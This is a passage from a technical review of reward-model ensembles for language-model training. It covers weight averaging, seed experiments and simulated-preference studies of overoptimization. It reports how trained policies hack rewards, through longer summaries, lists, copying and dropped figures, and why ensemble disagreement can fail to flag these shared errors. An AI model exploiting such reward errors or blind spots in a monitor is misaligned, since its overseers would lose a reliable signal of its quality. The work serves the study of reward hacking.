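moves along the straight line between them as λ goes from 0 to 1. The experimenter measures the loss L at several points on the line. The barrier is the largest value of

L(w(λ)) − [(1 − λ)L(w₁) + λL(w₂)],

which is how far the loss rises above a straight-line blend of the two endpoint losses. If the barrier is close to zero, the networks have linear mode connectivity.

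Neyshabur and colleagues found clear barriers between networks trained from scratch and none between pretrained copies. Some mixtures of two pretrained copies were slightly more accurate than either copy. This also held when one copy was trained on clip art and the other on photographs.

Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, ran the test on T5, a Google language model. They fine-tuned pairs of copies on two language tasks and tested 24 mixtures of each pair. Copies that saw the data in a different order stayed connected, and copies that started with different random noise added to their weights generally did too. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, copies trained on separate halves of the data also stayed connected. These changes resemble the ways of varying an ensemble that take little compute, and by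 this test none of them reliably moves a fully fine-tuned member into a different basin.

Copies of one pretrained model may stay alike even when they are trained toward different goals. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train copies of one 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on different rewards. For news summaries, one reward favored completeness and another factual accuracy. Models made by interpolating between the two copies' weights scored better on the two rewards than a linear interpolation of the copies' own scores. These copies were policies rather than reward models, but the result shows how similar language models can stay when they share a starting point.

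*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found exceptions among language models fine-tuned on three tasks, including recognizing paraphrases and judging whether sentences are grammatical. Fine-tuning copies of one pretrained model may lead to a small set of basins instead of just one, and models in the same basin tended to generalize in the same way when the type of text changed. A fine-tune ensemble could therefore contain members with different strategies if its runs landed in different basins. A developer could test for this by mixing the members' weights in pairs.

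The test can mislead in both directions. Two networks that compute exactly the same function can have a barrier between them, because reordering the units inside a layer, and adjusting the next layer to match, changes a network's weights but not its outputs. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, found that independently trained networks can be connected if they are wide enough. They made small image networks 16 or 32 times wider than usual and averaged the weights of pairs trained from different starting points. The averaged networks were only about 0.5 to 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the originals.

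### Scoring layers and low-rank adapters

When the members are only scoring layers on one frozen language model, that model turns a prompt and response into a list of features f, and a simple linear layer for member j computes

score = wⱼ · f.

The members can weight features differently, but they all receive the same features from the frozen model. If that model represents a good and a bad response identically, each member must give both responses the same score.

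Shared features can also make the members extrapolate alike. Suppose one feature measures confident tone. In the training comparisons it ranged from 0 to 1, and confident answers were usually better. Three members learn weights of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 for it. The language model then finds empty but very confident responses for which the feature reaches 5, so the members add 4.5, 5.0 and 5.5 undeserved points to the score. Their disagreement has grown, but only in proportion to the error. Subtracting one standard deviation from the mean still leaves 4.59 undeserved points, and the developer would have to subtract more than twelve standard deviations to remove the whole error.

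Such members can still disagree usefully about responses with unusual features. If the training comparisons never vary along some direction in feature space, plain gradient descent leaves each layer's random starting weights unchanged in that direction, so the layers can score a response that does vary along it differently. This may partly explain why the ten scoring layers Banerjee and colleagues trained on a frozen Gemma model gave such varied scores. However, that disagreement shows only that the features are unfamiliar, and a hacked response that exaggerates familiar features may not trigger it.

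Low-rank adapters allow more variation. An adapter of rank 16 changes a weight matrix W to W + BA, where A projects the layer's input onto only 16 directions and B maps the result to the layer's output. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the adapter adds 131,072 trainable numbers to about 16.8 million frozen ones. Every ensemble member keeps the same frozen matrix and therefore most of the same features, so some developers penalize similarity between the adapters.

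Qin and colleagues found evidence that adapters do not always leave members closer together than full fine-tuning does. They tested a different kind of adapter, a small module inserted between the model's layers, with about 2.4% as many trainable weights as full fine-tuning. When two of these modules started from different random weights, performance dropped sharply midway between their trained weights. Fully fine-tuned copies generally showed no such drop. The researchers could still connect the adapters by a curved path with low loss.

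The barrier may arise because new modules have no common order for their internal units, so averaging them mixes unrelated parts. In that case, the barrier would be weak evidence about whether their outputs differ. The LLaMA copies in *Rewarded soups* also used low-rank adapters, and they stayed connected. The main reason to expect similar errors from adapters is that they share features, but this needs direct tests on reward models.

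### Averaging the weights instead of the scores

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024), short for "weight averaged reward models", uses the fact that fine-tuned copies stay close. The method fine-tunes several reward models from one pretrained model, then averages their weights number by number to produce a single model. WARM runs only that model on each response, whereas an ensemble of ten runs all ten.

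The members need to be connected but not identical. To make them differ, Ramé and colleagues varied the data order, the learning rate and the dropout rate (the share of units that training randomly switches off). They also started members from different checkpoints of an earlier training stage.

A short approximation explains why averaging works. Let w̄ be the average of the members' weights. If each member's weights wⱼ are close to w̄, then

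score of member j ≈ score at w̄ + g · (wⱼ − w̄),

where g measures how the score responds to small changes in each weight. The differences wⱼ − w̄ add up to zero, so the last term cancels when a developer averages the members' scores. What remains is the score of the weight-averaged model. The last term is also the source of the disagreement between members, and a single averaged model has no such spread to read. A developer could keep the members and run them as well, but would then pay the usual cost of an ensemble.

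Successful averaging also doesn't prove that the members agree, because the term that cancels in the approximation can be large. For linear scoring layers on one frozen model, the approximation is exact, so averaging the weights always gives the same result as averaging the scores, even if one layer rewards a feature and another penalizes it equally. The Bradley-Terry loss is convex in these layers' weights, so it can't produce a barrier between them, and they pass the connectivity test whether or not they agree.

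#### What the experiments found

Ramé and colleagues tested WARM on summaries of Reddit posts. PaLM-L, a large language model, labeled the preferences, and the reward models were much smaller PaLM models. On 92,000 comparisons of summaries from other language models, mixing two reward models' weights was about as accurate as averaging their scores, at roughly 76%.

The two methods differed more clearly when the researchers flipped 25% of the training labels. The weight-averaged model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than the score average and was more accurate on the new summaries. In a simplified model of this effect, a feature that a training run learns with probability p contributes to the average score in proportion to p, but to the weight-averaged model in proportion to p². A quirk that appears in a fifth of runs therefore counts for 0.20 in the average score and 0.04 in the weight-averaged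 model, while a feature that every run learns counts for 1 in both.

Weight averaging can therefore remove more member-specific error than score averaging does, but it leaves shared error in place, a limit Ramé and colleagues acknowledge. If every member relies mainly on summary length, the averaged model probably will too.

They then trained language models against the different rewards and scored the results with a larger, separately pretrained reward model. The scores eventually fell as training continued, the usual sign of overoptimization, but averaging more reward models delayed the fall. Averaging ten delayed it longer than averaging six but did not improve the best result. With PaLM-L as judge, a language model trained with an average of six reward models beat one trained with the best single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons.

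These results support weight averaging as a way to get a better reward, but they are weaker evidence of how it compares with a full ensemble. The score-averaging ensemble had only two members, to limit computation, and the experiments included no penalty for disagreement. PaLM-L both supplied the training labels and judged the policies, so any mistaken preference it had would have counted as quality.

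Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes using an improved version of WARM in the reinforcement learning of a family of open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The rewards included the results of running code, checks against known answers to math problems, and scores from weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback. The code and math rewards don't depend on features that the reward models share, but they can't grade open-ended answers.

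### Linking weights to errors on hacked responses

A developer needs to know how strongly ensemble members' errors correlate on the responses that optimization favors. The experiments above instead measured accuracy on ordinary test data, predictions on unfamiliar images, or the quality of a finished policy. Low test loss is weak evidence of how errors correlate. Fort and colleagues followed curved low-loss paths between independently trained networks and found that predictions changed considerably along the way while accuracy stayed nearly constant.

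In a direct test, experimenters would train some pairs of reward models from one pretrained model and others from separately pretrained ones. They would optimize a language model against each pair, have independent judges rate the highest-scoring responses, and measure the barrier between the two models' weights and the correlation of their errors. The errors would have to be measured on the optimized responses, because two reward models can make different mistakes on ordinary answers and still overrate the same hack. If the correlation rose as the barrier fell, developers could use weight comparisons as an early warning of shared errors. Otherwise they would still need outside checks.

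## Seed experiments: what changes when members are pretrained separately

Nobody appears to have run that full comparison of weights and errors, but *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) compared the errors. Its pretraining runs differed only in their random seed, so the experiment shows how much of the difference between reward models comes from pretraining and how much from fine-tuning.

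### Twenty-five reward models per task

The language models were versions of T5 with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. At each size, Eisenstein and colleagues ran pretraining five times on C4, a large collection of web text. No run got through the whole collection, so the five models read different samples of the same source. The researchers then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, which gave them 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks:

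- **Summarization.** The policy summarizes Reddit posts, and the reward models learn from human comparisons of such summaries.
- **Helpfulness.** The policy writes an assistant's next turn in a conversation. The reward models learn from half of a set of 44,000 comparisons, and the other half goes to the policy.
- **Factual consistency.** The policy summarizes news articles in a sentence or so. The reward models learn to judge whether one text follows from another, so their training data are labeled text pairs instead of comparisons.

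Pretrain ensembles take one member from each pretraining run, while fine-tune ensembles take five members from a single run. Both draw on this pool, so they are the same size and were trained on the same labels.

### Equal accuracy, different choices

The 25 models were nearly equally accurate on held-out data similar to their training data. The 3-billion-parameter models chose the preferred summary 71.4% of the time (standard deviation 0.8 points) and the preferred helpful answer 69.2% of the time (standard deviation 0.6 points). The largest standard deviation for any size and task was 1.2 points.

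The reward models behaved much less alike on responses that optimization had selected. Machine learning researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the training data and the usual accuracy test don't determine how a model will behave on other kinds of input. In a shorter workshop paper, *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues observe that even best-of-n favors responses on which reward models are more likely to disagree.

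The table gives the share of prompts on which two reward models picked the same response out of 16. Two models choosing at random would agree about 6% of the time.

| Member size | Summaries, same pretraining run | Summaries, different runs | Helpfulness, same run | Helpfulness, different runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 69.5% | 44.7% | 62.0% | 40.6% |
| 770 million | 65.1% | 39.4% | 57.9% | 41.3% |
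| 3 billion | 56.7% | 40.0% | 54.7% | 43.6% |

At every size, two models from different pretraining runs picked different responses more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining run agreed more often. Eisenstein and colleagues correctly stress that greater size does not close this gap, but in their results it narrowed between the smallest and largest models, from 25 to 17 percentage points on summaries and from 21 to 11 on helpfulness. This was mostly because models that shared a pretraining run agreed less often as they grew. Three sizes are too few to tell how much of the gap would remain in a much larger model.

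The researchers also measured how much a reward model overrates its top-ranked output. They took the summary that one model ranked first out of 64 and compared that model's score for it with the scores from other reward models.

| Member size | Score from the model that picked it | Score from models of the same run | Score from models of other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 |
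| 770 million | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
| 3 billion | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

At 3 billion parameters, models from other pretraining runs scored the winning summary 0.53 points lower than the model that picked it did. Models from the same run scored it 0.25 points lower, so comparing scores within a run revealed less than half of the overrating. At the two smaller sizes, it revealed less than a third. The true overrating may be larger, since an error shared by all 25 models would raise all their scores.

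This matters for developers who use one reward model to check another. Eisenstein and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of the data, optimized against one and measured progress with the other. Both models had the same pretraining, so the second may have missed much of the reward hacking.

Fine-tuning seeds, at least, still matter in more recent reward models. *ActiveUltraFeedback* reports a test with five training seeds on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a public benchmark for reward models. The overall score varied by only about 0.011, but the score on the Ties part of the benchmark varied by 0.072. When the seed was fixed, repeated runs varied by only 0.008 on Ties. Here too, an average can hide large differences between members.

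### Best-of-n results

Separate pretraining also led to better final answers. For summaries, Eisenstein and colleagues drew 64 candidates per post, took the one each type of scorer rated highest, and compared it with an ordinary summary from the same policy. A reward model built on T5-XXL, a larger T5, judged each pair. With 3-billion-parameter members whose scores were averaged, the pretrain ensemble's top-rated summary won 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the fine-tune ensemble and 85.3% for the average single model. Ensembling within one pretraining run therefore added 2.0 percentage points, and separate pretraining added another 2.7.

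With 32 candidates, the gains on helpfulness were smaller. A single model scored 77.9%, a fine-tune ensemble 80.5% and a pretrain ensemble 81.6%. The three ranked in the same order at every size on both tasks.

Most of this benefit seems to come from averaging, and little from the disagreement. For the pretrain ensemble of 3-billion-parameter models, subtracting the standard deviation from the mean lowered the win rate on summaries from 90.0% to 89.5%, and taking the minimum lowered it to 88.3%. With the 220-million-parameter models, subtracting the standard deviation raised the win rate from 72.1% to 73.1%. In 2026, Afrin and Shihab used five existing reward models to choose among answers to math problems, and similarly found that none of the more elaborate rules for combining scores picked reliably better answers than the plain mean.

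### How the evaluator changes the result

T5-XXL was trained on the same preference data as the reward models it was used to evaluate, so it may share some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on those data. They prompted it with each pair of responses in both orders, sampled eight judgments per order and took the majority.

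| Best-of-n win rate, 3-billion-parameter members | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, judged by T5-XXL | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Summaries, judged by PaLM 2 | 77.5% | 79.7% | 82.3% |
| Helpfulness, judged by T5-XXL | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Helpfulness, judged by PaLM 2 | 77.5% | 81.8% | 81.3% |

On summaries, PaLM 2 gave every method a lower win rate, but the differences between methods barely changed. On helpfulness, the advantage of separate pretraining disappeared. The fine-tune ensemble scored half a point higher, which could easily be due to chance, and both ensembles still clearly beat a single model. The case for separate pretraining in best-of-n is therefore solid for summaries but doubtful for helpfulness. No human raters checked either result.

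### Reinforcement learning results

Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further than best-of-n does, so it is a harder test of the reward models. The table gives the trained policy's average T5-XXL score on helpfulness, again with the mean as the combining rule. A smaller β means a weaker KL penalty.

| Member size | β | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
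| 220 million | 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 220 million | 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |
| 770 million | 0.05 | 1.83 | 2.09 | 2.10 |
| 770 million | 0.025 | 1.51 | 2.20 | 2.29 |
| 3 billion | 0.05 | 2.02 | 2.15 | 2.20 |
| 3 billion | 0.025 | 2.32 | 2.48 | 2.55 |

With the smallest members, halving the penalty lowered the fine-tune ensemble's score by 1.46 points, slightly more than the single model's 1.38. The pretrain ensemble also overoptimized, but lost only 0.53. With 770-million-parameter members, both ensembles kept improving where the single model got worse. Cutting β to 0.01 lowered the score of the largest single models too, from 2.32 to 2.25, while both ensembles improved.

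The smallest members are also a hard test of the disagreement penalty, because their errors did the most damage. At β = 0.025, subtracting the standard deviation raised the fine-tune ensemble's score slightly, from 0.04 to 0.24, but lowered the score of the pretrain ensemble, whose members are more varied, from 1.22 to 0.64.

On summaries, separate pretraining helped most clearly with 770-million-parameter members. When β fell from 0.03 to 0.01, the policy's score dropped from 1.66 to 1.56 with a fine-tune ensemble and rose from 1.85 to 2.04 with a pretrain ensemble. At 3 billion parameters, the two were nearly level at β = 0.01, with scores of 2.36 and 2.37, and the fine-tune ensemble was slightly ahead at β = 0.03. Two policies trained with the same β may not have moved equally far, though. Eisenstein and colleagues also plot the score against the distance moved, and conclude that pretrain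 ensembles consistently give the better trade-off on both tasks.

T5-XXL's scores showed overoptimization of pretrain ensembles only when their members were the smallest models. PaLM 2's judgments also favored the pretrain ensembles, especially on helpfulness, but on that task they showed reward hacking after the policy had moved a shorter distance from its starting point. An evaluator trained on the same labels as the ensemble, as T5-XXL was, seems to detect reward hacking late.

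For factual consistency, ensembles of either kind improved only slightly on single models, and separate pretraining made almost no difference. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that the task is so narrow that every reward model rewards the same simple strategy. Overall, they draw more cautious conclusions about ensembles than Coste and colleagues, who worked with simulated preferences.

### Five hacks that survived

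The researchers then read the outputs of trained policies to find out what the ensembles had missed. They compared policies trained against a pretrain ensemble with policies trained against each of its members, and tracked five features of the text.

- **Lists.** About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were in list form. After reinforcement learning the share was about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members, including on questions where a list made a poor answer.
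- **Longer summaries.** Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length under the ensemble, and grew substantially under every member.
- **Copying.** The longest run of text that a summary shared with its post grew from 28.2 to 49.1 characters on average.
- **Shorter news summaries.** Training for factual consistency had the opposite effect on length, which fell quickly under the ensemble and all its members.
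- **Missing numbers.** Fewer of those news summaries contained any figures. A vague sentence without figures is hard to contradict, but it also tells the reader less.

The evidence that every member shared the error is strongest for the four summary hacks. For lists, three of the five members were enough to skew the mean. The other two might have scored lists differently, and their disagreement could then have given some warning.

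Two of the hacks began as weak patterns in the human labels. Preferred Reddit summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones and copied slightly more, and reinforcement learning pushed both tendencies far beyond anything in the data. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the reward for them did not begin this way. It may come from something else the members had in common, such as the web text used in their pretraining, or from a quality that labelers valued and that often appears with lists.

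Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the shared hacks to how ensembles behave far from their training data. Earlier work on a simple two-class problem found that members disagree near the boundary between the classes, where the data are consistent with different answers. Far from the data, members tend to extend the same trend and so agree, despite having no evidence there. A policy that doubles the length of its summaries has moved into such a region. The researchers did not test this explanation directly. They expect other uncertainty estimates to fail in the same way unless the estimates account for a response's distance from the training data, and they suggest Gaussian processes, a statistical method whose uncertainty grows with that distance.

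Another of their results seems to suggest the opposite. Every 2,000 training steps, they sampled five responses to each prompt from the policy and measured how similarly the reward models ranked them. The rankings became less similar during training, most of all between models from different pretraining runs and with a weak KL penalty. If the members increasingly disagreed, their disagreement should have flagged the hacks.

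The two results are compatible because each ranking includes only responses from the same policy. Suppose all five sampled answers are lists and every member gives lists two undeserved points. The bonus raises all five scores equally, so their order doesn't change. The members then rank the answers by smaller features, on which they differ. A developer who monitored this measure would see disagreement rising during training, but wouldn't learn from it that every member overrates lists.

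### What the seed isolates and what stays fixed

The experiment isolates the effect of the pretraining seed better than any comparison of existing models could, because models from different developers also differ in data, architecture, size and training method. Here only the seed changed, so the advantage of pretrain ensembles must come from differences that arose during pretraining. Separate starts probably put the members in different basins of the loss landscape, though the researchers did not check this. The experiment can't separate the effect of the initial weights from that of the text sample.

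All 25 reward models used the same architecture, pretraining corpus and preference labels, so they share any error that comes from these. The results therefore show the gain from changing the seed alone, which is smaller than the maximum gain that diversity could offer.

Of the three, the labels are the best-documented source of shared error. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models from seven base models, with 350 million to 13 billion parameters, on votes from a legal advice forum. It then scored identical answers with and without an opening such as "I am a woman." The reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 preferred the version with that opening in 98.8% of cases. The base models had different patterns of preference among such openings before this training but similar ones afterwards, most clearly for gender.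 Separate pretraining would not have exposed this error, because the models acquired it from the labels.

Reward models can also amplify patterns in the labels, as they did with summary length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined four reward models trained on one widely used preference dataset and found that they often relied more heavily on certain surface features than human judges did. It traced part of this difference to an imbalance in the training data.

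### Does the result hold for newer models?

As of late 2026, no one seems to have repeated the full seed design with larger models. Afrin and Shihab still cited the 2023 experiment when they wrote in August 2026 that diversity from before fine-tuning is more useful than diversity from fine-tuning alone.

The likely reason is the memory and compute that separately pretrained models require. The later ensemble methods that *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews mostly reduce these requirements by sharing one model between several scoring layers, training low-rank adapters or averaging weights. The ten scoring layers that Banerjee and colleagues trained on one frozen model had 20,480 trainable weights in total and, together with that model, took up 9.3 gigabytes. Ten separate reward models would have needed about 90 gigabytes, plus the compute to pretrain each one.

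Newer work confirms that pretraining has lasting effects on a reward model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma 2 (2 billion) on the same preference data with the same settings. They then scored every word fragment in the models' vocabularies as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama version tended to give higher scores to words about achievement and freedom, and the Gemma version to words about love and friendship. With 77,000 comparisons, this gap narrowed early in training and then persisted. *RewardBench 2* also finds that reward models slightly favour text written by their own base model, whichever preference data they were trained on.

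These studies compare model families, which differ in far more than their seed, so they can't show how large the seed effect is today. Christian and colleagues found that, with a second dataset, the difference between Llama and Gemma largely faded after the reward models trained on about 100,000 comparisons, although one built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both. The helpfulness models in *Helping or Herding?* trained on about 22,000. With that much more preference data, differences between pretraining seeds might also fade, reducing a pretrain ensemble's advantage.

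There is stronger evidence that separate pretraining fails to stop reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on math problems. The reward was the average judgment of four separately pretrained models: the Qwen model itself and frozen models from Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral. All four were prompted language models rather than trained reward models. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single evaluator, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising.

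Current reward models still share errors, though not always the ones from 2023. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of the RewardBench 2 ranking. The oldest favored long answers, but several newer ones penalized length so heavily that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected. But all five models preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same answer with an admission of doubt. Adding such an admission to correct answers cut the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. An ensemble of these five might disagree about length and so give some warning, but it would probably miss unjustified confidence.

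The size of the benefit from changing the seed alone is therefore the weaker part of the 2023 result. The largest models in the seed experiment were close in size to the 8-billion-parameter reward model that topped the RewardBench 2 ranking in early 2026, but they used much older pretraining and preference data. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides public language models from ten pretraining seeds at each of five sizes, so the experiment could be repeated cheaply. The largest of these models has only 410 million parameters, so a test at current sizes would still require paying for several full pretraining runs.

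## Simulated-preference experiments: when ensembles prevent overoptimization

The seed experiments used human labels, so the researchers had to use other language models to judge new responses. A simulated-preference experiment doesn't need these judges, because true quality is defined as the score a gold reward model gives. In this setting, ensembles of copies of one pretrained model almost eliminated overoptimization, whereas with human labels even separately pretrained members had shared several hacks.

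### How the gold model method works

Gao and colleagues replace human labelers with a gold reward model and train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. They always label the response with the higher gold score as preferred. During optimization, they score the policy's responses with both the gold model and the trained one, and the gap that opens between the two scores is the error that optimization has exploited.

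Gold scores are much easier to obtain than human labels, so the experimenters can optimize much further. Gao and colleagues chose the form of their best-of-n curve from runs with up to 1,000 draws, and that form then held for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, d(a − b·log d), where d is again the square root of the KL divergence.

They also worked out which errors can make the gold score fall. Suppose the learned score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve. Each extra point of learned score then brings, on average,

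Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

points of gold score. If the two variances are equal, this is half a point. Averaging five members with independent errors would raise it to 0.83, and averaging five with an error correlation of 0.6 would raise it to 0.60. It is always positive, so noise of this kind can't make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike the training data, so an ensemble that prevents overoptimization must reduce errors on those responses.

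The method leaves out a second source of overoptimization, the gap between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues call this its main limitation. They also warn that their results might not hold in real settings because reward models may be substantially correlated.

### Five small members and one large judge

Coste and colleagues rebuilt the setup with public models to test ensembles. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. The reward models were made from Pythia models of the same size or smaller, which had 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters without their original output layers. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model that the AlpacaFarm project had trained on human preferences.

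The policy generated two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model labeled the pairs. Coste and colleagues kept one clean copy of the labels and made another with a random 25% flipped, to imitate disagreement between human annotators. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data, differing only in their random seed. After five passes through the data, the reward models scored the preferred response higher in 60 to 75% of held-out pairs.

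#### Best-of-n

The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 responses for each of 1,000 prompts. When the ensemble members had 44 million parameters and the labels were clean, every rule for combining their scores raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single reward model. With noisy labels, the gain was about 75%. Taking the minimum score or penalizing variance showed no overoptimization in either case, but when the scores were simply averaged, the gold score still rose and then fell with noisy labels.

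The clean-label result is a weak test of whether ensembles prevent overoptimization, because Coste and colleagues found it hard to observe any with clean labels within 12,500 draws. The percentages are also hard to interpret, since the zero point of a reward score is arbitrary. Win rates are clearer, so the table shows how often the gold model scored the ensemble's final answer higher than a single reward model's, with noisy labels and a variance weight of 0.5.

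| Member size | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance penalty | Reinforcement learning, mean | Reinforcement learning, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n, most of the gain came from using an ensemble, and the penalty added 1.5 to 3.6 percentage points, except at 44 million parameters, where it added only 0.4. In reinforcement learning, the penalty added 7 to 8 points, though those figures vary by 3 to 4 points depending on which single model is used for comparison.

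Held-out loss also did not predict which of the single reward models would overoptimize. With clean labels, the 44-million-parameter model with the highest held-out loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. All of them had the same pretraining and labels, so at least some of the exploitable errors in this experiment were specific to individual models, which is the condition an ensemble needs.

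#### Reinforcement learning

Overoptimization was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. Over 3,000 training steps without a KL penalty, using the ensemble's minimum reward or penalizing its variance reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it without a notable loss in quality. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a KL penalty of 0.2, and its policy ended with a clearly lower gold score. With noisy labels, using the ensemble's mean reward worked best at a KL penalty of 0.1.

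Both penalties may be needed because they limit different errors. The variance penalty steers the policy away from responses the members disagree on, and the KL penalty limits how far it can move towards responses they all overrate. This is a guess, because Coste and colleagues did not measure the two kinds of error separately.

The results held up when 35% of the labels were flipped, and when training was extended to 10,000 steps with 44-million-parameter members. Ensembles of four were clearly better than ensembles of three, but a fifth member usually added little. In the simple error model, a fifth member lowers the error variance of the mean from 0.25 to 0.20 if errors are independent, but only from 0.70 to 0.68 if their correlation is 0.6. The small gain from a fifth member is consistent with correlated errors, but it is too rough a measure to show that the errors are correlated.

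### Disagreement rose when the policy exploited the mean

Coste and colleagues tracked the variance of the ensemble members' scores during reinforcement learning. With clean labels, the variance started low. It almost tripled when the policy optimized the mean score, but rose only a little when the objective also penalized variance. With noisy labels, the variance started much higher, then grew about 2.5 times when the policy optimized the mean and about 20% with a variance penalty weighted at 0.1.

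The best evidence so far that disagreement can work as a warning is that the policy optimizing the ensemble's mean reward moved towards responses on which its members disagreed. A developer watching the variance would have seen this happen.

The flat variance under the penalty is harder to interpret, because the penalty trains the policy to keep it flat. The variance would also stay flat if the policy moved towards responses that all the members overrate. Only the gold score showed that the answers were still good, and developers working with human preferences don't have one.

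### Why human labels gave a different result

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute their more cautious conclusions to several differences between their design and that of Coste and colleagues. The most important difference is probably the kind of label.

Randomly flipped labels have no pattern that a model could learn and apply to new responses. A network can fit them only by picking up accidental features of individual examples, and which ones it picks up depends partly on the seed. The much higher starting variance with noisy labels and the larger gain from ensembling both support this explanation. The five members could still share some of the resulting errors, because they all saw the same flips. Human labels also contain patterned errors that every member can learn, such as the slight preference for longer summaries in the seed experiments.

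Small reward models probably helped the ensembles too. In Eisenstein and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs on helpfulness, ensembling brought the largest gains when the members were smallest. But the 1.3-billion-parameter members in the table above had the highest win rates in best-of-n, so size is not the whole explanation.

#### What the gold model can't reveal

The gold model has errors of its own, but the experiment uses its scores as the measure of quality. Errors that the ensemble members learn from its labels therefore go undetected, as they would with an anchor that shared the ensemble's bias. If the gold model overrates long answers, for example, a policy that exploits this will appear to improve. The T5-XXL evaluator in the seed experiments had a milder version of this problem.

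Coste and colleagues also published sample answers, including some to a question about the airport closest to Seattle. The policy trained on a single reward model repeated itself at length, while the policies trained on ensembles gave more readable answers. But the policy trained on the ensemble's minimum reward placed Seattle-Tacoma airport about 43 miles away, and the one trained with the variance penalty placed it about 70 miles east of the city. The airport is less than 15 miles south of downtown. One prompt is weak evidence, and a policy this small would invent distances under almost any reward, but five reward models with 44 million parameters each would probably all miss such an error.

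An experimenter could test the effect of patterned label errors by adding a bonus for lists to the gold score when labeling the data and leaving it out when measuring quality. The ensemble members would then share a known error, and the experimenter could see how much harm it does under each rule for combining their scores.

#### How far the policies trained

Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each strength of the KL penalty, while Coste and colleagues tracked the scores during each run. Eisenstein and colleagues object that a policy partway through training may not yet have found the highest reward available at its distance from the initial policy, so it may not have exploited the ensemble fully. The 10,000-step run answers part of this objection, since the gold score stayed close to its best. But that run used only the 44-million-parameter members,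 and policies optimize more slowly against large reward models. Coste and colleagues had to double the training time for their 1.3-billion-parameter members to make the differences between methods clear.

These differences make the two sets of results compatible. The cautious rules worked well against errors from noise and chance, and Coste and colleagues did not give the ensemble members a shared bias that the gold model lacked.

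### Measuring unfamiliarity instead of disagreement

Some later methods estimate uncertainty from a single reward model. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, measure how unfamiliar a response is to the reward model's last layer. If f is the list of features that this layer receives, then

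uncertainty = b · √(fᵀM⁻¹f),

where M adds up f·fᵀ over all the training responses, plus a small constant for stability, and b sets the scale.

If length is the only feature and its value is about 1 in all 10,000 training responses, M is about 10,000, and a new response with the same value has an uncertainty of 0.01b. If the policy pushes the value to 5, the uncertainty rises to 0.05b. It rises even if every member of an ensemble would have rewarded the extra length equally, so this measure can flag some shared errors that disagreement misses. But it doesn't measure whether the unusual response is bad, so an excellent answer with the same feature value would get the same penalty.

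Zhang and colleagues tested the measure with a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model as the gold model and 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models as the reward model and policy. The uncertainty rose as the gap between the learned score and the gold score widened during training. On Reddit summaries, disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter ensemble members did not rise steadily with the gap, and using five members did not fix this. They attribute this to the smaller models' weaker grasp of the preferences, but an error shared by all the members would produce the same pattern, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

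They then trained on human preferences and had GPT-4 and human labelers compare the results. Subtracting the uncertainty from each score beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 50% to 30% on Reddit summaries, with the rest ties, and by 33.5% to 27% on assistant dialogues. Their full method looks for the last-layer weights, within a plausible range, that would be worst for the policy as a whole, and compares the policy's responses with reference answers. It beat a penalized ensemble by 77% to 20% on summaries, but the ensemble had smaller members and no reference answers, so this margin is weak evidence about the uncertainty measure itself.

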